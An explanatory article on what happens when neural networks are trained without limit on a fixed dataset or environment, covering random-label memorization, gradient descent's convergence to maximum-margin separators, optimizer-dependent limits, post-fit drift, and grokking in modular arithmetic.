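# Unlimited training steps on a fixed dataset or environment

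## What it means to keep training on the same data

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score on some task. Developers can repeat this on the same examples for as long as they like, well past the point where the network gets them all right. Unlimited training on a fixed dataset or environment is the limiting case, in which the examples or tasks stay the same while the number of adjustments grows without bound. This limit is worth studying because a network that behaves perfectly on its training material can still behave in almost any way on other inputs.

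### Parameters, loss and reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training examples. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, about 0.01 when it is 0.99, and zero only when it is 1.

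Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the update as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss and η for the step size. One such update is a training step. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, so a hundred epochs come to about 39,000 steps, during which the network meets every image a hundred times.

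Researchers hold some examples back from training and test the network on them to see whether it has learned more than the training answers. A network that does well on this held-out data generalizes. A network that fits every training example exactly interpolates the data, but further training can still change it. For example, a classifier can rank the right label first for every training image while still giving that label a probability below one. The loss is then above zero, the gradient does not vanish, and further steps keep changing the parameters.

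Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with an environment, such as a game or a simulator. An agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy's parameters so that the agent collects more reward over an episode.

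### Three senses of "fixed"

A finite dataset is fixed in the plainest sense: nobody adds to it, and any long training run must reuse it.

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a fixed dataset is a finite list of episodes. Most simulators are deterministic programs whose only source of variety is the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau argued in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that an agent trained long enough on a fixed seed will exhaust that variety, and that memorization is then inevitable. Game levels are often generated from seeds too. In Procgen, a set of games with such levels, agents train on 200 fixed seeds and are tested on the full range, according to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A list of maths problems that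 a language model attempts repeatedly is also a finite list of episodes.

Unlike a fixed dataset, a fixed generator keeps producing fresh samples under the same rules, so unlimited steps also bring unlimited data. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) contrasts a "real world", where the learner draws repeatedly from a stored set of samples, with an "ideal world", where every draw is new. In the ideal world, the network has no fixed set of answers to memorize, and its error on the next batch is already an error on unseen data. The puzzle of endless repetition arises only with finite datasets and finite lists of episodes, which are the subject here.

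In reinforcement learning, the agent's data can change even when the environment is fixed, because the data depend on the agent's actions. A given seed always produces the same starting state, but an episode of 20 moves with two possible actions per move has 2²⁰ possible action sequences, more than a million. As the policy changes, the agent visits different parts of the environment.

The number of seeds an agent must train on before it can handle other episodes varies widely. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about ten training seeds were enough for good performance on 100 new ones. In a version of a simulated throwing task with five goal boxes, only one of which earned reward, they found that 100 training seeds were too few.

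### Why a perfect fit leaves other cases open

Take a yes/no function of four binary inputs. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, from 0000 to 1111. Suppose that training covers twelve of them, all except the four that end in 11, and that in all twelve the right answer is "yes" exactly when the first input is 1. A function that fits the training data has no freedom on those twelve cases and complete freedom on the other four. So 2⁴ = 16 different functions fit perfectly. Here are four of them, with their answers on the unseen inputs:

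| Function | 0011 | 0111 | 1011 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if the first input is 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| The twelve stored answers, and "no" to anything else | no | no | no | no |
| Yes if the first input is 1 or the last two are both 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yes if exactly one of those two conditions holds | yes | yes | no | no |

If the simple rule in the top row is the true one, the bottom row is wrong on every unseen case. For any unseen input, eight of the sixteen functions output yes and eight output no, so a vote among them would tie, and a function picked at random gets two of the four right on average. More training on the same twelve cases adds no evidence. The choice among the sixteen functions must therefore come not from the data but from the network's architecture, its starting parameters, or the training method's tendency to favor some perfect fits over others,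 known as its implicit bias.

Even in a small problem, a huge number of functions can fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven binary inputs. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹. Choosing among these at random did no better than chance on the 64 unseen cases. Networks trained to zero error did much better when the target function was simple, meaning that its list of 128 answers compresses well, but they too did badly on very complex targets.

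Mingard and colleagues also weakened the network's preference for simple functions by drawing the starting parameters from a wider distribution, and again trained to zero error. These networks did clearly worse on simple targets. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one under the starting distribution, but the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the weaker preference was not enough to offset that growth.

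Choosing "at random" can mean drawing functions or drawing parameters. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that uses no gradient descent and instead draws its parameters uniformly from all the settings that fit the data, within a fixed architecture and with bounded weights. If some smaller network could also explain the data, this learner generalizes, with an error that shrinks roughly as wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. It generalizes because a function that a small network can compute corresponds to an enormous number of settings of the large one, and these far outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalize badly. This is like making some of the sixteen functions in the example much more likely to be drawn than others. The architecture may therefore be responsible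 for some of the generalization that people credit to the training method.

### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory ties good generalization to limited capacity. If a class of models is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. Large networks have far more parameters than examples, but before 2016 one could still hope that the theory applied to them, because gradient descent might reach only a modest part of what they could represent.

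Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* using CIFAR-10. The dataset has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers trained standard image networks on the true labels. Then they replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten, kept those labels fixed across epochs, and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. The figures below are percentage accuracies for networks trained without any added method for favouring simpler solutions.

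| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. The networks fitted labels that carry no information, which increased training time by only a small constant factor. They also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on training images with random labels and 0.11 per cent on the test images.

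Whether a network memorizes therefore depends on more than its capacity to do so. The Inception network that scored 85.75 per cent on new photographs could have memorized all 50,000 training labels, since it did so when the labels were random. The standard remedies did not make the difference either. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero at each step, raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent, and Inception could still fit the random labels with it switched on.

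A single network can also both learn general patterns and memorize exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize the exceptions afterwards.

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, drew the blunt lesson that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on new examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to the air of mystery. A polynomial of order 150 can fit pure noise as well, and it still recovers simple curves if the fitting procedure penalizes the higher powers more heavily. On this view what counts is which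 fits a model prefers, and the number it could represent matters little. An old bound makes the point exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

R(h) is the error rate of function h on new cases, R̂(h) is its error rate on the training data, n is the number of examples, and P(h) is the weight given to h before anyone saw the data. The CIFAR-10 training images can be labelled in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, so no P can give a typical random labelling a weight of more than about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The square root in the bound then exceeds 1, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. If a function makes no training errors and can be written in 10,000 bits using a code chosen in advance, the bound on its error rate is about 0.26.

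The bound holds for any P, but it is only useful if P happened to favour a function that suits the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise this problem in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that how simple a single function looks depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to success on new data. Their objection seems right. A preference for simple functions helps with photographs because of something about photographs, and one has to check case by case whether a network's preference suits its task.

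Random labels follow no rule that a network could learn and apply to new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting parameters. The networks' predictions came to match almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their predictions differed more and more as training went on, while each network grew more confident in its own. With true labels, disagreement stayed low throughout. So when labels are random, a network's answers on new images depend on its starting parameters, and high confidence doesn't show that it has learned a rule.

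Calling the network a table is a slight idealization. If it stored each answer separately, the number of times it had to see an image to learn its label should not depend on how many other images there were. Attri and Guth found that this number fell as the dataset grew. Their fitted curve for random labels gives roughly 59 viewings with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. Part of the drop may come from the extra steps in each epoch of a larger dataset, but some of it remained when they enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps per epoch about constant. They could not identify the mechanism.

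Zhang, Ballas and Pineau applied the test to reinforcement learning by scrambling rewards. They divided the states of a pole-balancing task into bins and, in some of the bins, multiplied the reward by a random factor that differed from seed to seed. An agent with one training seed learned the scrambled reward. With 100 seeds, the network could not store all the scrambled rewards, and it followed the true reward until every bin was scrambled. Too little capacity can therefore prevent a network from memorizing its data as a lookup table, although ample capacity does not cause it to do so.

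An agent could also learn a goal. A lookup-like policy matches situations to ones from training and repeats the actions that earned reward there, while a goal-directed policy keeps steering toward the same outcome when the situation changes. The two can act identically on the training episodes, just as the sixteen functions agree on their twelve cases. Does unlimited training on the same cases produce a table, a rule or a goal? If the answer varies between setups, what determines it?

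## A linear classifier trained without end

Theory gives the exact limit of endless training for a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "yes" if the sum, written w·x for weights w and inputs x, is positive and "no" if it is negative. The boundary between the two answers is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't move the boundary, so only the direction of w affects the answers. The length of w affects the confidence, because in logistic regression, the standard version, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

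The correct label y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A dataset is linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly, which means y(w·x) is positive for every example. When a dataset is separable, there are usually infinitely many directions of w that separate it. Even randomly labelled data are separable when the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, provided no input is a linear combination of the others, so a linear model can memorize too.

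### The maximum-margin theorem

The margin of a separating direction is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin separator is the direction with the largest margin. It is the direction of ŵ, the shortest vector w for which y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction, although the margin appears nowhere in the loss. From any starting point, and with any small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

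w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable dataset. The weights grow without limit, but only like log t. Their direction approaches that of ŵ with an error of order 1/log t, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) never reaches zero because each example contributes log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which is positive for any finite w. The gradient never reaches zero either, because a small move along any separating direction lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent with small steps still drives the gradient toward zero, which can only happen if the weights go to infinity.

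Once an example is well classified, its contribution to the weight update is roughly proportional to e^(−y(w·x)). As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, therefore outweigh the rest. The growing part of w becomes a combination of these few examples, as the maximum-margin solution requires. Deleting any other example would leave the limit unchanged, whereas deleting an example from a table of stored answers would remove its answer.

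### Two points worked through

Take two positive examples, (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the exponential loss e^(−w·x), which is almost equal to the logistic loss when w·x is large. The total loss is e^(−3w₁) + e^(−w₂). Let the steps be so small that training becomes a continuous motion in time t, starting from zero weights. Each weight then moves at a speed equal to minus its slope:

dw₁/dt = 3e^(−3w₁) and dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂).

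By the first equation, e^(3w₁) grows at the constant rate 3e^(3w₁) × 3e^(−3w₁) = 9. It starts at 1, so it equals 1 + 9t. In the same way e^(w₂) equals 1 + t. Therefore

w₁ = ⅓ log(1 + 9t) and w₂ = log(1 + t).

The shortest vector with 3w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1 is (⅓, 1), so the theorem predicts that w₁/w₂ tends to 1/3. For large t, log(1 + 9t) is close to log t + log 9, which gives

w₁/w₂ ≈ 1/3 + (log 9)/(3 log t) ≈ 1/3 + 0.73/log t.

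| Time t | Training loss | w₁/w₂ | Distance from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.439 | 0.106 |
| 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.386 | 0.053 |
| 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.360 | 0.027 |

Halving the error requires doubling log t, which means squaring t. The error next halves at t = 10²⁴ and reaches 0.01 at about t = 10³². In the theorem's notation, ρ(t) settles at (0.73, 0). This term is left over from early training, when the farther point had more influence on the weights. It never disappears, but it becomes small relative to the growing log t term.

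The classifier gets both training points right from the start, but its answers for other points keep changing. For example, it classifies the point (−20, 7) as "no" until w₁/w₂ drops below 0.35, which happens at t = 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. On a real computer using steps of size 1 and double-precision numbers, that answer would never change, because the updates become too small to alter the stored weights at around t = 3 × 10¹⁴.

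The margin improves sooner than the direction. It is already 0.916 at t = 10³, and its maximum is 0.949. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a good margin on most of the data long before the direction converges, so slow convergence need not delay generalization.

### When the validation loss rises

Suppose (−4, 1) is a new example whose correct label is "yes". The classifier gets it right only if w₁/w₂ is below 1/4, which never happens. Over the times in the table, the logistic loss on this example rises from 5.2 to 7.5 to 12.1 because the weights grow, which makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. Soudry and colleagues showed that a single validation example on the wrong side of the limiting boundary is enough to make the validation loss grow like log t. The number of errors can stay constant or fall over the same period.

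They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem does not cover such a network, but the figures resemble its predictions:

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
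| 2000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have lowered accuracy by several points here, so Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate.

That advice depends on the maximum-margin direction being a good one, which it may not be when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies data whose labels are partly random even given the input, with so many dimensions that the training set is still separable. As training continues, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 although the true ones do not, and the expected loss on new data grows without bound. Accuracy can also suffer. For a broad class of these problems, gradient descent stopped at the right moment needs a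 number of examples polynomial in the target accuracy, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, both the loss and the error rate on new data got worse once the classifier began to fit every label. The ideal stopping time in the paper's proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

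### Squared loss and weight decay

The squared loss ½(w·x − y)², often used when the target is a number, has a minimum at finite weights. For a single example x = (1, 2) with target 1, every w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so training that starts from zero moves only along that direction and converges to (0.2, 0.4), the shortest w that fits perfectly. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at every step, so further training soon has almost no effect on the weights.

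*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for linear models that gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the perfect fit nearest the starting point. In the example, starting from (1, 1) leads to (0.6, 0.2). The starting point therefore permanently affects the answers, whereas under the logistic loss its effect on the direction shrinks to zero.

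Weight decay also produces a finite endpoint, because at some length the pull toward zero balances the pull of the data. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the two-point problem gives the conditions 3e^(−3w₁) = λw₁ and e^(−w₂) = λw₂. With λ = 0.01 the weights stop at about (1.72, 3.39), a ratio of 0.508, and with λ = 10⁻⁶ the ratio is 0.393. The ratio approaches 1/3 only as λ shrinks to zero, so endless training with fixed weight decay does not in general give the maximum-margin separator. In ridge regression, which combines the squared loss with weight decay, the slow shrinkage of the weights can also delay good predictions on new data until long after the model fits the training data.

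Stopping early has a similar effect to weight decay. Without decay, the ratio at t = 100 is 0.491, close to the endpoint for λ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex losses, suitably matched early stopping and weight decay give weight vectors whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees and whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

### Other optimizers, other margins

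Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other methods use a different measure of length. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, and sign descent changes every weight by the same amount. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data with exponential loss, each such method maximizes the margin defined by applying its measure of step length to w.

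A single positive example at (1, 2) is enough to separate the three methods. All of them fit it from the first step, and training without end leads to these limits:

| Method | Length of w measured by | Limiting direction | Answer at (3, −1) | Answer at (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | (1, 2) | yes | yes |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | no | yes |
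| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight (max norm) | (1, 1) | yes | no |

Coordinate descent suits problems where few inputs matter.

Adam, a popular optimizer for large networks, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. All parameters then move at similar speeds, much as in sign descent. With a decaying step size, Adam approaches the max-norm separator in linear models. But this result leaves out ε, a small constant that practitioners add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. As the fit improves, the gradients shrink until ε dominates the divisor, and from then on Adam behaves like gradient descent.

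Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long the change takes. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the updates take on the order of (log 1/ε)² steps to become gradient-like. For the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 steps times a constant that depends on the data. The classifier is still close to the max-norm separator at that point, and getting a fixed distance closer to the Euclidean one takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. A run of practical length may therefore end near the max-norm separator even though the limit is the Euclidean one. The late change can raise or lower accuracy on new data.

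Even without ε, apparently minor settings affect Adam's limit. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean separator if it uses one example per step and to the max-norm separator if it uses all of them. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. With more than two layers and a constant step size, no single norm describes the margin that Adam maximizes. Adam's scaling of each parameter settles at values that depend on the path taken, and different starting weights lead to different limiting directions on the same data. If the step size decays fast enough, Adam again maximizes the max-norm margin, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). The same paper finds that Muon, a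 newer optimizer that treats weights as whole matrices, maximizes a margin based on how much each matrix can stretch a vector.

### What carries over to deep networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), is homogeneous if it has no constant terms (biases), and L is then the number of layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies the normalized margin, which is the smallest value of y times the output over the training set, divided by the length of the parameter vector raised to the power L. It proves that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. The loss tends to zero, and the parameters grow like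 (log t)^(1/L), more slowly than in the linear case.

The direction of the parameters approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, known as a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be one. In a linear classifier it is always the global optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved the same for fully connected deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. But they also constructed a dataset on which a two-layer ReLU network trained from random parameters has a positive probability of converging to a point that is not even a local optimum. One neuron keeps growing while another stays fixed, so the fixed neuron's share of the network shrinks to zero, and the network does not reach the larger margin that using both would give.

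Lyu and Li trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs. With a constant step size, the normalized margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at the end and still rising slowly. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also made the networks noticeably harder to fool with small changes to the images. The margin thus moved in the direction the linear theory would suggest, but for a deep network nobody can calculate the endpoint in advance, the way one can for two points in a plane.

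### Drift after a perfect fit

Under the squared loss, gradient descent stops at the first perfect fit it reaches. In a network with more parameters than examples, the perfect fits typically form a connected surface, and random noise in the updates can keep the parameters moving along it. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analysed this motion for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step. In their main example, each step also adds a fresh random error, +δ or −δ, to the label.

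A model with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let its output be uv and its target 1, so that the perfect fits form the curve uv = 1. If r is the error at some step, including the label noise, the update is u → u − ηrv and v → v − ηru. Multiplying out shows that each step changes u² − v² to

(u² − v²)(1 − η²r²).

Without noise, r goes to zero and u² − v² settles at whatever value it has by then. With noise, the errors cancel on average but r² stays near δ², so u² − v² keeps shrinking by a fraction η²δ² per step until u and v are equal. From u = 2 and v = 0.5, with η = 0.01 and δ = 1, it takes about 46,000 steps to shrink u² − v² by a factor of 100.

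Li and colleagues proved the general version. With step size η, SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to settle near the surface of perfect fits. It then drifts along that surface at a speed of order η², so a substantial change takes on the order of 1/η² steps. With label noise, the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian. This trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives, and it measures how steeply the loss rises around a fit. In the two-parameter model, the trace on the curve is u² + v², which is smallest at u = v = 1.

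All the perfect fits of that small model give the same output, but in larger models the drift can change the answers on new data. Li and colleagues studied a linear rule in d dimensions with only κ nonzero weights, and wrote each weight as u² − v². When the parameters start large, gradient descent without noise needs on the order of d examples to learn the rule, and training longer on fewer examples does not help. With label noise, on the order of κ log d examples are enough. The noise moves the parameters to a fit with few nonzero weights, even though it carries no information about the rule.

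The noise has to persist after the model fits the training data. Ordinary noise from random batches disappears at that point, because every batch has zero gradient once every example has zero loss. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a direct test in which a network started at parameters that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training labels but did badly on new images. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there, but SGD with label noise moved away and came within one percentage point of the test accuracy of normal training.

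The drift also depends on the optimizer. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, found the same 1/η² time scale for Adam. With label noise, however, Adam lowers a different measure of sharpness, the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In sparse regression, this let Adam recover the true rule from less data than SGD needed. Adam did no better than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix as a product of several matrices.

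## A network that finds the rule long after memorizing the answers

A network that has memorized its training data can switch to a general rule much later, with no new data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in small networks that filled in arithmetic tables, and gave the effect its name. In the paper's best-known run, the network fitted the training half of a table within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to get the other half right.

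### Half a table of answers

Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96. Numbers wrap around after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Power and colleagues gave every number its own symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 13 comes after 12. They trained the network on a random share of each table's entries and tested it on the rest. The network was a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 400,000 parameters.

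Half of the 97 × 97 addition table has about 4,700 answers. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits to store, so all of them take about 31,000 bits. A network of this size can easily store that much. The rule fits in one line: add the two numbers, and subtract 97 if the sum is above 96.

The million-step run used division modulo 97, whose table is almost the same size, and no weight decay. Accuracy on the unseen half barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and came close to 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000, roughly 100,000 epochs at the usual batch size of 512. The loss on unseen entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

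The delay grows quickly as the training share shrinks. Power and colleagues measured it on a table of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where each entry is the result of doing one reordering and then another. When the training share was between 25 and 30 per cent, each percentage point cut from it raised the median time to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen entries by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, cutting the share from 30 to 25 per cent makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training entries hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With a large training share, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together.

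On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries. That run was a tenth as long as the one on division, so we can't tell from it whether the network would generalize with unlimited training.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network to see what it had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,800. They used Adam with weight decay and trained on the whole training set at each step, so each step was one epoch. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 steps.

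The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns cancel, just as multiples of 113 do. The network used several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes around k times. The calculation has four steps:

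1. The input layer converts a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. The middle layers multiply these together to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The output layer adds up these cosines over all the frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

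For example, 100 + 30 is 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at every frequency. A single frequency barely separates 17 from some wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, 25 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, their cosines add up to 5 for 17, about 1.4 for 25 and about −2 for 18.

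Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Blocking the ten directions in which the network represents the sines and cosines of the sum raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The formula is the same for every pair, so it also works for pairs outside the training set.

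Once they knew the five frequencies, they could trace how the rule formed. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized answers and did not use these frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss depended more and more on them, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat because the memorized answers added wrong scores on those pairs, which outweighed the rule. From step 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers, and only then did the loss on unseen pairs fall sharply. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change.

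Other networks solve the task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that researchers have named the algorithm above the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza", and that one network can contain several algorithms side by side. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simpler one-layer networks without attention use about half of the available frequency numbers, enough to cover every distinct frequency, while transformers use far fewer. Training settings also affect which mechanism appears. These differences don't show up in accuracy on the table, because every correct algorithm gives the same sums.

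### Two circuits and a price for each

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that training replaces memorized answers with the rule, even though both fit the training data perfectly, because memorizing needs larger parameters to give the right answers with the same confidence. Greater confidence takes larger parameters, and weight decay penalizes the squared length, or norm, of the parameter vector. A circuit is a part of the network that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. It is efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm.

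A small calculation shows how the competition works. Suppose that on each training example the rule circuit adds g to the right answer's score and the memorizing circuit adds m. The cross-entropy depends on the total, g + m. Let p and q be the norms that the rule and the memorized answers need per unit of score. If scores grow in proportion to the parameters, the penalty is proportional to p²g² + q²m². For a fixed total, it is smallest when

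g/m = q²/p².

The rule supplies four fifths of the score if the memorized answers need twice as much norm as the rule, and one fifth if they need half as much. These shares don't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They determine the accuracy on unseen pairs, where the rule favours the right answer and the memorizing circuit favours arbitrary ones. If the scores grow like the square of the parameters or faster, as they can in networks with several layers, the penalty is smallest when whichever circuit needs less norm supplies the whole score.

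Each extra example gives a memorizing network one more answer to store, whereas the rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size, above which the rule would need a smaller parameter norm than memorizing to reach the same score, and below which it would need a larger one. To test the premise, they trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric rule. For the same score, the memorizing networks' norm grew with the dataset, while the rule-following networks' norm stayed flat.

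This explains why the network ends with the rule, but the delay also requires the rule to form more slowly than memorization. Varma and colleagues simulated two ready-made circuits and found that test loss dropped late when the more efficient circuit learned more slowly. The delay vanished when both learned at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the rule was the less efficient circuit. They do not know why rules form more slowly in real networks, or why the delay grows so fast as the data shrink.

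### Ungrokking

If the balance depends on the size of the dataset, a network that has found the rule should lose it if training continues on far fewer examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table for addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 entries, until the networks got every entry right, and then continued training them on a small subset. The remaining examples all obeyed the rule. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table still fell to near zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100 per cent. The researchers call this ungrokking.

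The drop came within a narrow range of subset sizes, and changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved it, as expected from the ratio above. Varma and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 more steps on each of the other arithmetic and reordering tasks they tried, and found similar drops in many of them. This is strong evidence for their account because they predicted the effect before looking for it.

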